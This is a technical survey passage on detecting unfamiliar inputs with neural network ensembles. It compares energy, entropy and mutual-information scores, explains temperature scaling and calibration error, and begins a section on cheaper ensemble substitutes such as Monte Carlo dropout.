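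One network with energy scored about the same as five networks with ensemble entropy, 88.56 against 88.21, and had a clearly lower FPR@95. For a single network using MSP, switching to energy would add about four points and takes almost no extra computation, while training four more networks and keeping MSP would add about two. Combining the two changes by averaging energy across the networks gave the best overall result.

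That near-tie depends on the mix of test sets. Energy's largest leads were on the tissue slides and the random noise, which look nothing like ImageNet. Without those two sets and the colonoscopy frames, the mean over the other six is 86.3 for five networks with entropy and 85.2 for one with energy. On Near-ImageNet-200 the ensemble leads by almost four points, and energy averaged over five networks is still below every other ensemble score. This fits the OpenOOD results, where energy was strong on far-OOD images and often worse than MSP on near-OOD ones. If the expected unfamiliar images closely resemble the known classes, an ensemble scored by entropy compares better with a single network scored by energy than it does in the overall averages.

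### Why members that are already unsure cannot disagree much

High mutual information requires members that are confident and contradict each other. If each member spreads its probability over many classes, their predictions overlap. The decomposition makes this exact, because ensemble entropy cannot exceed $\log K$:

$$\text{MI} \le \log K - \frac{1}{M}\sum_m H(p^{(m)}).$$

For the unclear image, with three classes and an average entropy of 1.089, mutual information can be at most 0.01. The limit is looser with 200 classes, but Xia and Bouganis saw the same tendency. Each member's predictions tended to be uncertain on their unfamiliar images, which kept disagreement low on the images that average entropy identified best.

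Xia and Bouganis found that adding mutual information to average entropy, which gives ensemble entropy, made detection slightly worse on iNaturalist and OpenImage-O but better on Textures. Among images with the same average entropy, familiar and unfamiliar ones had much the same mutual information, except that Textures images had slightly more than familiar images.

Disagreement can also add only a limited amount to ensemble entropy. Mutual information among $M$ members cannot exceed $\log M$, which is 1.61 for five networks, while average entropy over 200 classes can reach 5.30. In the experiment, mutual information varied far less than average entropy, so the two entropy scores ranked images in nearly the same order.

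Mutual information did best only on ImageNet-O. Xia and Bouganis suggest that the ensemble members have room to contradict each other on these images because the images provoke confident predictions. They point to a similar result in machine translation, where disagreement detected when systems confidently copied an unfamiliar input instead of translating it. Disagreement may therefore be useful as a second check on images that an entropy or energy threshold fails to reject, though this experiment did not test the combination.

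Xia and Bouganis propose that the ensemble's gain comes from averaging the scores of imperfect detectors that make different mistakes, rather than from disagreement. Each detector is a network with its score. Suppose a system rejects images with a score above 0.5. One network scores an unfamiliar flower at 0.8 and an unfamiliar texture at 0.4, while another scores them at 0.4 and 0.8. Each network misses one image, but the average is 0.6 for both images, so the ensemble rejects both. Diversity still matters in this account, because averaging cancels detection errors that vary between members. An ensemble classifies familiar images more accurately for the same reason.

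Xia and Bouganis use Jensen's inequality to support averaging the members' scores. If one converts each score into a probability that the image is unfamiliar, the logarithmic loss of the averaged probability is never higher than the members' average loss. The guarantee concerns the average member, so a single good network can still beat an ensemble of mediocre ones. It doesn't depend on which score the members use, so Xia and Bouganis expect other good post-hoc scores to gain from averaging too.

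### Why a single network becomes unsure at all

This account requires each network to detect unfamiliar images better than chance, which is not obvious. Ordinary training does not penalize high confidence on unfamiliar images, and in simple two-dimensional examples softmax confidence grows as a point moves away from the data. Yet Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021), in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, found AUROCs from 75% to 99% for softmax scores in the literature, with purpose-built methods typically adding one to five points. They give two reasons why softmax confidence works this well.

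The first is the arrangement of the final layer. A network computes the logit of class $i$ from its final features $z$ and a weight vector $w_i$:

$$f_i = \lVert w_i \rVert \, \lVert z \rVert \cos\theta_i,$$

where $\theta_i$ is the angle between the two. Pearce and colleagues proved that, under simplifying assumptions, the loss is lowest when the weight vectors have equal length and point as far apart as possible, with $\cos\theta = -1/(K-1)$ between any two. For three classes, that is 120 degrees. They found that trained networks come fairly close to this arrangement. It leaves a large region between the classes where confidence is low, and unfamiliar images can land there.

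A test of this effect used a small network trained on three handwritten digits, with pictures of clothing as the unfamiliar images. Accuracy stayed around 99.5% even with the final weights frozen in poor arrangements, but only the ideal arrangement and freely trained weights gave a high AUROC.

The other reason is that a deep network's later layers respond mainly to features that distinguish the training classes, such as a dog's muzzle. An unfamiliar image usually lacks these features or has them in odd combinations, so $z$ is shorter or points between the class directions.

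Shortening $z$ or turning it away from the nearest class's weight vector lowers the confidence. For example, suppose three classes have weight vectors of length one, 120 degrees apart. If $z$ has length 4 and points along one of these vectors, the logits are (4, −2, −2) and the top probability is 99.5%. If its length drops to 1, the logits are (1, −0.5, −0.5) and the top probability is 69%. If $z$ keeps its length of 4 but points halfway between two of the vectors, the logits are (2, 2, −4) and the top probability is just under 50%.

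To test filtering more directly, Pearce and colleagues gave a digit classifier about 100 million random black-and-white patterns. The patterns it classified with the highest confidence were noisy but contained traces of the digits. They think the two-dimensional examples are misleading because such a small input leaves nothing to filter.

They also investigated why softmax scores fail. They trained ResNet-18 networks on each of five small image sets, using the other four as unfamiliar data. Softmax entropy reached an average AUROC of 88.4%, while a score based on the density of the training features reached 92.6%, so about four points of the shortfall from 100% came from how softmax uses the features. They attribute the remaining 7.4 points to overlap, where familiar and unfamiliar images produce the same final features, so no score computed from those features can separate them. With CIFAR-100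 as the familiar set, overlap accounted for 17.5 points.

An ensemble could plausibly help with overlap, because an image that one network confuses with a truck may produce different features in another. Pretraining can also reduce overlap. The density score was close to 100% with fine-tuned, pretrained networks, although the data sets (satellite images, tissue, pets, flowers and bean leaves) were easy to tell apart. Pearce and colleagues suggest studying ensembles to strengthen these two mechanisms, an idea close to averaging imperfect detectors.

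### Could one larger network do the same?

An ensemble of four networks has four times the parameters of one, so the fair comparison may be with a single larger network. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues made this comparison in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (2022), and also tested whether disagreement between members adds anything to the members' own uncertainty. They trained five copies of each architecture, using ten architectures on CIFAR-10 and three on ImageNet.

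For most of the analysis, they replaced entropy with $U(p) = 1 - \sum_k p_k^2$, which splits in the same way. The uncertainty of the averaged prediction equals the members' average uncertainty plus the variance of their probabilities. For the disputed image, this gives 0.667 = 0.185 + 0.482.

The test data were new or altered images of the training classes. CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2 are new collections that follow the original procedures, CINIC-10 has CIFAR-10's classes but takes pictures from ImageNet, and two further sets add blur, fog and other corruptions. Variance was higher on these images than on the original test images, as the usual argument predicts, but it had risen because the individual networks were less sure. When Abe and colleagues compared original and shifted images on which the members had the same average uncertainty, the difference in variance almost vanished. It was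 either a few percentage points at most or not statistically significant.

The size comparison was between an ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks and a single WideResNet-18-4, which is four times as wide as a ResNet-18. Both had a Brier score (lower is better) of 0.084 on CIFAR-10 and 0.210 on CIFAR-10.1. They also improved on a single ResNet-18 for largely the same images. Their per-image gains had a correlation of 0.81 on CIFAR-10 and 0.76 on CIFAR-10.1, about as high as one would expect between two equally good ensembles.

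For the Brier score, the gain from averaging on an image, called the Jensen gap, equals the variance of the members' predictions for that image. If a larger network gains on the same images, then this disagreement mainly indicates where more capacity would help, rather than where the training data run out.

Finally, Abe and colleagues tested robustness. Across many single networks, accuracy on the original test images closely predicts accuracy on shifted ones. Ensembles followed the same trend, so they were more accurate on shifted images only to the extent that they were more accurate on the original ones. Mixing architectures within an ensemble did not change this. The same pattern held for two proper scoring rules and a measure of calibration.

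Theory supports part of this. Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2024), in *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, studied random-feature models, in effect networks in which only the last layer trains, with more features than training examples. They proved that an infinite ensemble of such models predicts exactly what one infinitely wide model does. The variance among members at a point $x$ is therefore

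$$\mathrm{Var}[h(x)] = \mathbb{E}\big[(h(x) - h_\infty(x))^2\big],$$

the expected squared change in the prediction when one member $h$ is replaced by the infinitely wide model $h_\infty$. Only under special assumptions, such as Gaussian features, does this variance match a standard Bayesian measure of uncertainty. The proofs cover regression, so they make Abe and colleagues' findings more plausible for classifiers without proving them.

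The main limitation for rejection is that Abe and colleagues did not test new classes, since all their shifted sets keep the training classes. Their finding about disagreement still seems to apply to new classes, because Xia and Bouganis made the same kind of comparison with them and got a similar result.

The finding about larger networks carries over less well. Xia and Bouganis (2023), in *Window-Based Early-Exit Cascades for Uncertainty Estimation*, trained five sizes each of EfficientNet and MobileNet-V2 on ImageNet, and paired each network with a second copy trained from another seed. They scored images by averaged energy and measured how many unfamiliar images from OpenImage-O and iNaturalist the system accepted. Larger networks generally accepted fewer, but scaling up EfficientNet, for example, did not always help on iNaturalist. Adding the second copy reliably reduced the number accepted.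 They note that earlier work with ResNets and different unfamiliar images had found steadier gains from size.

A larger network can match an ensemble's gains in accuracy and robustness, but an ensemble is the safer use of extra computation for rejecting new classes. Abe and colleagues still consider ensembles a reliable way to improve a given model, since training one network to match an ensemble isn't always straightforward. Neither comparison includes broadly pretrained networks, where the choice of starting network can matter more than the number of ensemble members.

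### Disagreement in work from 2025 and 2026

In most of the more recent results, mutual information is a weak score by itself. Raina drew 500 networks from the weight distribution of a Bayesian neural network and compared three scores. The values are AUROCs in percent.

| Familiar | Unfamiliar | Mutual information | Entropy of the average | Logit disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 95.81 | 98.77 | 98.14 |
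| MNIST | Omniglot (characters) | 96.00 | 99.82 | 99.39 |
| MNIST | KMNIST (Japanese characters) | 97.32 | 97.29 | 97.80 |
| MNIST | NotMNIST (letters) | 95.41 | 96.00 | 95.89 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 94.77 | 96.65 | 96.84 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 89.79 | 90.30 | 89.76 |
| CIFAR-10 | Places365 | 93.69 | 94.51 | 95.28 |
| CIFAR-10 | Textures | 93.86 | 94.90 | 95.02 |

Mutual information did worse than entropy on seven of the eight sets. Raina's score measures disagreement on logits. It takes each network's logit $z_m$ for the top class in the average prediction, divides it by the sum of these logits over all networks to get $\eta_m$, and computes $1/\sum_m \eta_m^2$. With three networks, the score reaches its highest value, 3, when the logits are equal. Low values suggest an unfamiliar image. This score matched entropy overall, doing better on four sets and worse on the other four.

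The score reacts to low logits, as energy does, as well as to disagreement, and this may explain part of its success. Logits of (9, 8, 7) give 2.97, while (3, 2, 1) give 2.57, although the spread is the same. The 500 networks come from a single learned distribution, so they are probably more alike than the members of a deep ensemble.

*Quantifying the Uncertainty of Foundation Models with Singular Value Ensembles* reports a seemingly more favorable result, in which four fine-tuned transformers with CIFAR-100 as the familiar set had, on average, 3.2 times as much mutual information on CIFAR-10 images as on familiar ones. But a ratio of averages doesn't show how well a score separates individual images. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) gives an example with five networks trained on the records of intensive-care patients and tested on those of newborns. The variance of the members' predictions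 was 2.72 times higher for newborns and mutual information was 2.32 times higher, but variance had a slightly lower AUROC (0.750) than mutual information (0.752).

In that experiment, both measures of disagreement clearly beat MSP, which reached 0.701, possibly because medical outcomes are hard to predict even for familiar patients. Low confidence would then be a poor sign of unfamiliarity, as with the ambiguous digits. The experiment used a single ensemble and tables of measurements, so its result is only weak evidence about images.

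Training can also make disagreement more informative. *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* trains several final layers on one shared network to agree on familiar satellite images and disagree elsewhere. For one architecture, this raised the AUROC of mutual information by 2.1 to 2.7 points on four unfamiliar sets, compared with ordinary training of the same layers. The AUROC was also higher than that of mutual information from five full networks on all four sets. For a second architecture, the method performed about as well as the five networks.

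Adding members to an ensemble does not necessarily make their disagreement more useful. In *Disagreeing for All the Wrong Reasons*, Bernardino and Aparicio (2026) simulated a human team looking for the wrong answers of ensembles with 3 to 50 members. When the team could review 10% of cases, the share of errors it caught was 13 to 65 percentage points lower if cases were ranked by disagreement rather than by ensemble entropy.

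In their model, each member's logit combines the true signal, an ambiguity shared by all members and the member's own noise. More members give a better estimate of how noisy the individual members are, but averaging also removes more of that noise from the final prediction. They proved that, when the ensemble classifies by its average logit, the extra information that disagreement can give about errors shrinks at least as fast as $1/M$, where $M$ is the number of members. The shared ambiguity remains, but it does not make the members disagree. The errors were simulated and did not come from images of new classes, but the same limit would apply to any unfamiliar image that misleads all the members in the same way.

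## Calibrating the confidence and what that does to rejection

MSP, entropy and mutual information all use a network's probabilities, which often don't match its accuracy. For example, a classifier may be right on only 80% of the images it classifies with 95% confidence. Calibration corrects this mismatch, which matters to anyone who reads the confidence as the chance of a right answer. Rejection depends on how the scores rank the images, so calibration improves rejection only if it improves the ranking.

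### Expected calibration error

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, call a classifier perfectly calibrated if, for every value $p$, a share $p$ of its predictions at confidence $p$ is right:

$$\mathbb{P}(\hat y = y \mid \hat p = p) = p,$$

where $\hat y$ is the predicted class and $\hat p$ its probability. A test set has few predictions at any exact confidence, so expected calibration error (ECE) groups them into bins of equal width. It compares the share of right predictions in each bin with the bin's average confidence and weights the gaps by the number of images:

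$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\bigr|.$$

Suppose a test set has 200 images that fall into two confidence bins. On 100 of them the confidence averages 95% and the classifier gets 85 right. On the other 100 the confidence averages 65% and the classifier gets 60 right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 10 and 5 points, and the bins are the same size, so the ECE is the average of the two gaps, 7.5%.

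ECE changes with the number of bins, and because it uses the absolute difference between confidence and accuracy, it doesn't show whether the confidence is too high or too low. Ao, Rueger and Siddharthan (2023), in *Two Sides of Miscalibration*, add that errors can cancel when a bin holds overconfident predictions for one class and underconfident ones for another, so the bin's average confidence may be close to its accuracy.

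Guo and colleagues found that a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100 had an average confidence well above its accuracy, while a five-layer network of a 1990s design was close to calibrated. ECE rose with depth and width, with batch normalization (a common way to stabilize training) and with weaker penalties on large weights. They suggest, without claiming proof, that once a large network classifies nearly every training image correctly, it can lower the cross-entropy further only by becoming more confident. In one run, the test error fell from 29% to 27% while the cross-entropy on the same images got worse.

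Overconfidence is no longer the rule, however. Ao and colleagues examined ready-made ImageNet networks and found that most of the transformers were underconfident. One Swin transformer had an ECE of 8.7%, mostly because its confidence was too low. The transformers were probably underconfident because popular training recipes for them include label smoothing and mixup, which lower confidence.

### Fitting the temperature

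Guo and colleagues compared several repairs and found that the simplest, temperature scaling, was often the best.

1. Set aside labeled familiar images that the network did not train on. The validation images used for choosing other settings will do.
2. Run the finished network on them and store the logits.
3. Find the one number $T > 0$ that minimizes the average log loss, $-\log p_y(x;T)$, where $y$ is the true class and
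$$p_k(x;T) = \frac{e^{f_k(x)/T}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)/T}}.$$
4. At use, divide every logit by $T$ before applying softmax.

A temperature $T$ above 1 lowers the confidence, and one below 1 raises it. Suppose a three-class network gives every held-out image a logit of 4 for its predicted class and 0 for the other two, so its confidence at $T=1$ is always 96.5%. If 80% of the predictions are right, the log loss falls from 0.84 at $T=1$ to its minimum of 0.64 at $T=1.92$, where the confidence matches the 80% accuracy.

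The best temperature $T$ is easy to find. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) shows that the log loss is convex in $1/T$, with a single minimum, as long as the network misclassifies at least one held-out image. If it classifies them all correctly, the loss keeps falling as $T$ approaches zero, and the procedure pushes the confidence toward 100%. This is a danger when the held-out set is small. Mattei and Loureiro suggest either requiring $T \ge 1$, so that scaling can never make the network more confident, or slightly smoothing the labels used for the fit.

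Temperature scaling never changes the predicted class, because dividing by a positive number keeps each image's logits in the same order. Mattei and Loureiro proved that no other linear rescaling of the logits has this property. Richer methods, such as multiplying the logits by a fitted matrix, can therefore change the classifier's predictions as well as its confidence. They also have many more parameters, so they overfit more easily.

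### Scaling an ensemble before or after averaging

With an ensemble, a builder could calibrate each member and then average, or average first and calibrate the result. Calibrating the members first tends to leave the ensemble underconfident. For any image,

$$\max_k \bar p_k(x) \;\le\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_m \max_k p^{(m)}_k(x),$$

because the members may favor different classes. The average confidence of a calibrated member equals its accuracy, so the ensemble's average confidence can't exceed the members' average accuracy. But the ensemble is usually more accurate than its members.

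On ImageNet, for example, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues' single network classified 77.8% of the images correctly, and their ensemble of five classified 80.9% correctly. If every member were calibrated, with an average confidence of 77.8%, the ensemble's average confidence would be at most 77.8%. That is at least 3.1 percentage points below the ensemble's accuracy, so its ECE would be at least 3.1%.

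It is therefore better to judge the temperature by the averaged prediction. The average consists of probabilities and has no logits of its own, but this is no obstacle, since Mattei and Loureiro show that scaling the logarithms of the probabilities gives the same result as scaling logits. The calibrated ensemble prediction is

$$\bar p_k(x;T) = \frac{\bar p_k(x)^{1/T}}{\sum_j \bar p_j(x)^{1/T}}.$$

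The temperature can be above 1, if averaging only partly corrected the members' overconfidence, or below 1, if it overcorrected. Scaling after averaging doesn't change the members' own probabilities, so average entropy and mutual information stay the same. Zhou and colleagues apply the same principle to pairs of unequal networks, fitting the weights of both networks to the combined prediction.

### Why calibration is not separation

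A classifier can be perfectly calibrated but useless for rejection. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, give the example of a classifier that returns the overall class frequencies for every input. On CIFAR-10, where the ten classes are equally common, it would give each class 10% on every image and be right 10% of the time, so its ECE would be zero. But it would give familiar and unfamiliar images the same score, so its AUROC would be 50%.

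The three-class network above has the same problem at $T=1.92$. Its accuracy and confidence are both 80%, but its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers.

A poorly calibrated classifier can also separate its right answers from its wrong ones perfectly. For example, a classifier that is right on 90% of familiar images might give 60% confidence to every right answer and 59% to every wrong one. With ten equal-width confidence bins, its ECE is 30%, yet a threshold between 59% and 60% would reject every error and nothing else.

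No known class is correct for an unfamiliar image, so a calibrated confidence would be zero, but the highest of ten softmax probabilities is always at least 10%. The held-out images used to fit the temperature are all familiar, so the fit contains no information about how the network responds to unfamiliar ones.

### How temperature changes the ranking

Temperature keeps the order of the classes within an image, but it can change the order of the images. This cannot happen with two classes, where the MSP depends only on the gap between the two logits, and dividing all the gaps by the same number preserves their order. With three or more classes the other logits matter too:

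| Logits | MSP at $T=1$ | MSP at $T=2$ | MSP at $T=1000$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 3, −10) | 0.731 | 0.622 | 0.3350 |
| (4, 2, 2) | 0.787 | 0.576 | 0.3338 |

At $T=1$ the second image looks more familiar. At any temperature above about 1.44, the first one does. A low temperature makes the MSP depend mostly on the gap between the top class and the runner-up, which is small for the first image. At a high temperature, the exponentials are nearly straight lines, so that

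$$\text{MSP}(x;T) \approx \frac{1}{K - \frac{1}{T}\sum_i \bigl(f_{\max}(x) - f_i(x)\bigr)},$$

and the ranking depends on the average gap between the top logit and all the others. That average is 7.5 for the first image and 2 for the second.

In *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, Liang, Li and Srikant (2017) say the first pattern is typical of familiar images. In their example, a CIFAR-10 image of a dog had a "cat" logit close behind "dog" and much lower logits for vehicles. An unfamiliar image from Tiny ImageNet had one large logit, and the rest were close together. Dogs share features with cats but not with trucks, whereas there is no particular reason for an unfamiliar image to resemble some known classes more than others. At $T=1$, the close "cat" logit lowers the softmax confidence for the dog image.

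A calibrating temperature above 1 can therefore help detection, though it isn't fitted for that purpose. In OpenOOD v1.5, Zhang and colleagues compared MSP with and without temperature scaling. On CIFAR-10, scaling raised the near-OOD AUROC only negligibly, from 88.03% to 88.09%. On ImageNet-1K, it raised the far-OOD AUROC from 85.23% to 87.56%, about halfway to the energy score's 89.5%. Calibrating thus gives a modest gain on some data, but the energy score needs no fitting and gains more on ImageNet-1K's far-OOD images. A system can still show people the calibrated confidence and use another score to reject images.

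Results from the first version of OpenOOD need more careful interpretation. Yang and colleagues chose $T$ from values between 0.1 and 1,000 according to how well each one separated familiar from unfamiliar validation images. Choosing $T$ this way tunes a detector using unfamiliar images, and it may leave the confidence badly calibrated.

Liang and colleagues do the same thing openly in their own method, ODIN. It combines a temperature with a small nudge to every pixel in the direction that raises the top probability. The nudge tends to raise that probability more for familiar images. Liang and colleagues tried temperatures from 1 to 1,000 and 21 sizes of nudge, and kept the setting that worked best on 1,000 held-out unfamiliar images. Raising the temperature improved detection up to about 100 and then made little difference, as the straight-line approximation suggests.

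In many of their tests, the best temperature was 1,000. If the top logit of a ten-class network leads all the others by 10, the confidence is 99.96% at $T=1$ and 10.1% at $T=1000$. The 10.1% is almost useless as an estimate of the chance that the answer is right, though it can still be a good score for ranking images.

For a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, with the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, ODIN cut the share of unfamiliar cropped Tiny ImageNet pictures accepted from 34.7% to 4.3%. The gain was small on images closer to the training data. When the network had learned 80 of CIFAR-100's classes and the unfamiliar images came from the other 20, the share fell only from 84.1% to 81.1%, and the AUROC rose from 76.6% to 77.8%. The held-out images used for tuning came from the same sets as the test images, so a builder who doesn't know which unfamiliar images will turn up should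 expect somewhat smaller gains, although Liang and colleagues report that the choice of tuning set seemed unimportant.

### Calibration when the images change

Ovadia and colleagues tested whether networks that are calibrated on ordinary images stay calibrated when the images change. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, then tested them on images with 16 kinds of corruption, such as blur, at five strengths each. They compared methods including temperature scaling, Monte Carlo dropout and ensembles of ten networks.

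Temperature scaling worked well on the original test images. The table shows the ECE in percent across the corrupted versions, including the lower and upper quartiles.

| Familiar data | Method | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Plain network | 5.7 | 12.7 | 28.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | Temperature scaling | 2.2 | 4.9 | 18.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | Dropout | 2.1 | 3.4 | 17.4 |
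| CIFAR-10 | Ensemble of ten | 3.1 | 3.7 | 11.0 |
| ImageNet | Plain network | 5.7 | 10.2 | 16.4 |
| ImageNet | Temperature scaling | 3.1 | 7.2 | 12.9 |
| ImageNet | Dropout | 1.7 | 4.3 | 10.9 |
| ImageNet | Ensemble of ten | 2.2 | 3.2 | 5.3 |

Temperature scaling was still better than doing nothing, and on the mildest CIFAR-10 corruptions it had a lower ECE than the ensemble. But its ECE rose quickly as the corruption got stronger, and on ImageNet its upper quartile was more than twice the ensemble's. The ensembles also had the highest accuracy on the corrupted images.

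This is probably because the temperature is a single number, fitted to the accuracy on clean images. Blur lowers the accuracy, and if the logits don't shrink enough to match, the network remains overconfident at that temperature. Averaging acts on each image separately, lowering the confidence when the members favor different classes.

Ovadia and colleagues also asked whether the ensemble's advantage came simply from its size. Doubling the number of filters in the single networks did not improve their accuracy or calibration under medium and strong corruption. Abe and colleagues' wider network performed about as well as an ensemble, but on the much milder shift to newly collected photographs.

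The methods ranked differently on MNIST. With rotated and shifted digits, nearly every alternative had a better Brier score than temperature scaling, and the best was a Bayesian network trained by variational inference, which learns a distribution for each weight. That method was hard to train on ImageNet, so the MNIST result is a limited guide.

Calibrating on familiar data can also make confidence estimates worse on altered data. Ovadia and colleagues took a set of online advertisements and randomly replaced some of the category labels in the input. On this altered data, temperature scaling raised the median ECE from 9.7% to 11.3% and worsened the Brier score.

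Ovadia and colleagues' tests with new classes matter more for rejection. When networks trained on digits saw letters, most methods gave confident predictions. When networks trained on CIFAR-10 saw house numbers, temperature scaling gave the highest entropy of all the methods. But Mattei and Loureiro show that raising the temperature raises the entropy of every prediction, including those for familiar images. The histograms show that the network became less sure about house numbers, but not whether it became easier to tell them from CIFAR-10 images.

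Two tests on data other than images compare familiar and new classes more directly. In the first, a text classifier was trained on ten newsgroups, and only the ensemble had consistently higher entropy on messages from ten other newsgroups. Temperature scaling hardly raised the entropy. The second test mixed DNA sequences from ten known classes of bacteria with sequences from 60 unknown ones. Above a given confidence, the ensemble's predictions were the most accurate, followed by dropout's and then temperature scaling's. But even for the ensemble, fewer than 65% of the predictions with at least 90% confidence were right, so every method was far from calibrated when the data included new classes.

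### Losses that calibrate during training

A builder can also try to prevent overconfidence during training. Three popular methods do this in different ways:

- Label smoothing softens the target. On CIFAR-10, for example, the network trains toward 91% for the true class and 1% for each of the others, instead of 100% and 0%.
- Mixup blends two training images and their labels, so that a picture made of 70% dog and 30% cat has those percentages as its target.
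- Focal loss multiplies the cross-entropy by $(1-p)^\gamma$, where $p$ is the probability of the true class. With $\gamma=2$, an image at 90% gets a weight of 0.01 and one at 50% a weight of 0.25, so the network has little reason to become more confident about images it already classifies well.

Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2023) found in *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction* that the methods improved calibration. For a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, mixup lowered the ECE from 4.14% to 2.97% and focal loss lowered it to 1.60%. Zhu and colleagues then used AUROC, in percent, to measure how well the MSP separated right from wrong answers on familiar test images. In a follow-up, *Revisiting Confidence Estimation*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) report the same measure for temperature scaling fitted on validation images.

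| Method | CIFAR-10: ResNet / WideResNet / DenseNet | CIFAR-100: ResNet / WideResNet / DenseNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 90.76 / 93.24 / 92.87 | 85.00 / 87.75 / 86.46 |
| Temperature scaling | 89.15 / 92.30 / 91.05 | 84.66 / 87.55 / 85.82 |
| Focal loss | 90.70 / 91.86 / 92.31 | 84.22 / 86.89 / 85.62 |
| Mixup | 86.93 / 91.18 / 91.17 | 84.03 / 87.47 / 86.26 |
| Label smoothing | 81.89 / 85.30 / 84.45 | 82.85 / 86.76 / 85.32 |

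No method beat ordinary training in any column. Label smoothing did worst, trailing ordinary training by about eight or nine points on CIFAR-10. Mixup was clearly worse than ordinary training on CIFAR-10, but for some of the CIFAR-100 networks the difference was within the spread between runs. The differences for focal loss were mostly small. Zhu and colleagues saw a similar pattern on ImageNet.

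Mixup also often makes the classifier more accurate, which this table doesn't show. On CIFAR-100, it lowered the average error rate over all possible rejection rates for the WideResNet and the DenseNet, even though it made them slightly worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones. That can be a good tradeoff if the goal is to reduce the number of wrong answers the system gives.

Zhu and colleagues trace the harm to how these methods lower confidence on all images, including those the network classifies correctly and easily. Under label smoothing, the clearest photograph of a dog has the same 91% target as a barely recognizable one, so confidence becomes a weaker indicator of how hard each image is. The confidence scores of right and wrong answers then overlap more. In their experiments, mixup and label smoothing lowered the overall ECE but raised it for correct predictions alone, because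 these had become underconfident.

Low ECE and good separation also depend on different properties of the scores. ECE is low when the share of right answers in each bin matches the bin's confidence, so 100 predictions at 80% should include 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones. But separation is best when right and wrong answers never share a confidence level.

In the later paper, Zhu and colleagues make this precise with a decomposition that holds for strictly proper scoring rules. Let $S$ be the network's probabilities, $C$ the actual class frequencies among all images that receive the same $S$, $Q$ the true probabilities for the individual image and $Y$ its label. With $d$ as the penalty for the difference between two of these,

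$$\mathbb{E}[d(S,Y)] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[d(S,C)]}_{\text{calibration}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[d(C,Q)]}_{\text{grouping}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[d(Q,Y)]}_{\text{irreducible}}.$$

Suppose a classifier assigns 80% confidence to its predictions for a group of images, but the chance of being right is 100% for half of them and 60% for the other half. The average is 80%, so the calibration term is zero, but the grouping term is nonzero because both halves get the same score. A method based only on calibration therefore doesn't need to separate the two halves.

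Temperature scaling, by contrast, leaves the network unchanged and can only reorder its images by confidence. Its losses were correspondingly smaller, between 0.2 and 1.8 points. Even when Zhu and colleagues chose the temperature on the test images, they gained at most about a quarter of a point. A plausible explanation is that a network that confuses a dog with a cat usually has the two logits close together, and a higher temperature gives that gap less weight. The same change can help with unfamiliar images, for which the average gap is more informative, so these losses are compatible with the gains in OpenOOD v1.5.

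Ao and colleagues reply that calibration can help catch errors if the method is right. They took ready-made ResNet-50 networks for Tiny ImageNet, ranked the test images by entropy, handed the most uncertain ones to an expert, and measured the accuracy on the rest. Temperature scaling and their own variant of it both did better than the uncalibrated network. The variant adjusts the temperature for each class according to whether the network is over- or underconfident about it. This divides the logits by different numbers, so it can in principle change the predicted class.

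Ao and colleagues' result disagrees with Zhu and colleagues' less than it seems to, because Ao and colleagues ranked images by entropy rather than MSP, and temperature reorders images differently under the two scores. They also show one curve per method with no spread between runs, which makes small differences hard to judge. The two groups agree on label smoothing. In Ao and colleagues' test, it gave the highest accuracy when the system answered every image but fell behind once the expert had taken just 5% of them.

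Better calibration doesn't have to weaken the separation between right and wrong answers, either. Zhu and colleagues also trained networks to reach flat minima, regions where small changes to the weights hardly raise the loss. They combined two known techniques, averaging the weights over the later part of training and minimizing the loss under the worst small change to the weights. For the ResNet on CIFAR-10, this lowered the ECE from 4.14% to 0.50% and raised the AUROC for right against wrong answers from 90.76% to 93.76%. Confidence fell on wrong answers and stayed high on right ones. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the AUROC rose from 79.45% to 84.72%.

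## Cheaper substitutes for a full ensemble

An ensemble of five networks needs five training runs, five times the storage of one network, and five passes for every image. The substitutes reduce these requirements by sharing some or all of the weights between members. Most substitutes reduce only some of the requirements, so the choice depends on whether training, storage, or prediction time is the obstacle.

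| Method | What differs between members | Training | Storage | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full ensemble | All weights, trained separately | One run per member | One network per member | One pass per member |
| Monte Carlo dropout | Which units are switched off | One run | One network | One pass per sample |
| BatchEnsemble | How strongly each layer scales its inputs and outputs | One run, but up to nearly the time of a full ensemble | Slightly over one network | The computation of one pass per member, done together |
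| MIMO, packed ensembles | Separate paths inside one network | About one run | About one network | About one pass |
| SWAG | All weights, sampled near one solution | One extended run | Often many networks | One pass per sample |
| Last-layer Laplace | The final layer, sampled | One run and a short fit | One network and a covariance matrix | One pass and many cheap final layers |
| Last-layer ensemble | The final layer, trained | One run and a short fit | Slightly over one network | One pass and many cheap final layers |
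| Perturb and Correct | One hidden layer and the layer after it | One run and a short fit | About one network | One pass per member from the changed layer onward |

### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout is a training technique that keeps a network from relying too heavily on any one unit. At each training step it switches off a random share of the units, for instance 10%, and scales up the others to compensate. Normally all units are on once training ends. Monte Carlo dropout, which Gal and Ghahramani proposed in 2016 as an approximation to a Bayesian neural network, keeps the random switching on:

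1. Train one network with dropout.
2. Run each new image through it $T$ times, with a fresh random selection $m_t$ of units switched off each time.
3. Average the probabilities: $\bar p_k(x) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p_k(x; m_t)$.

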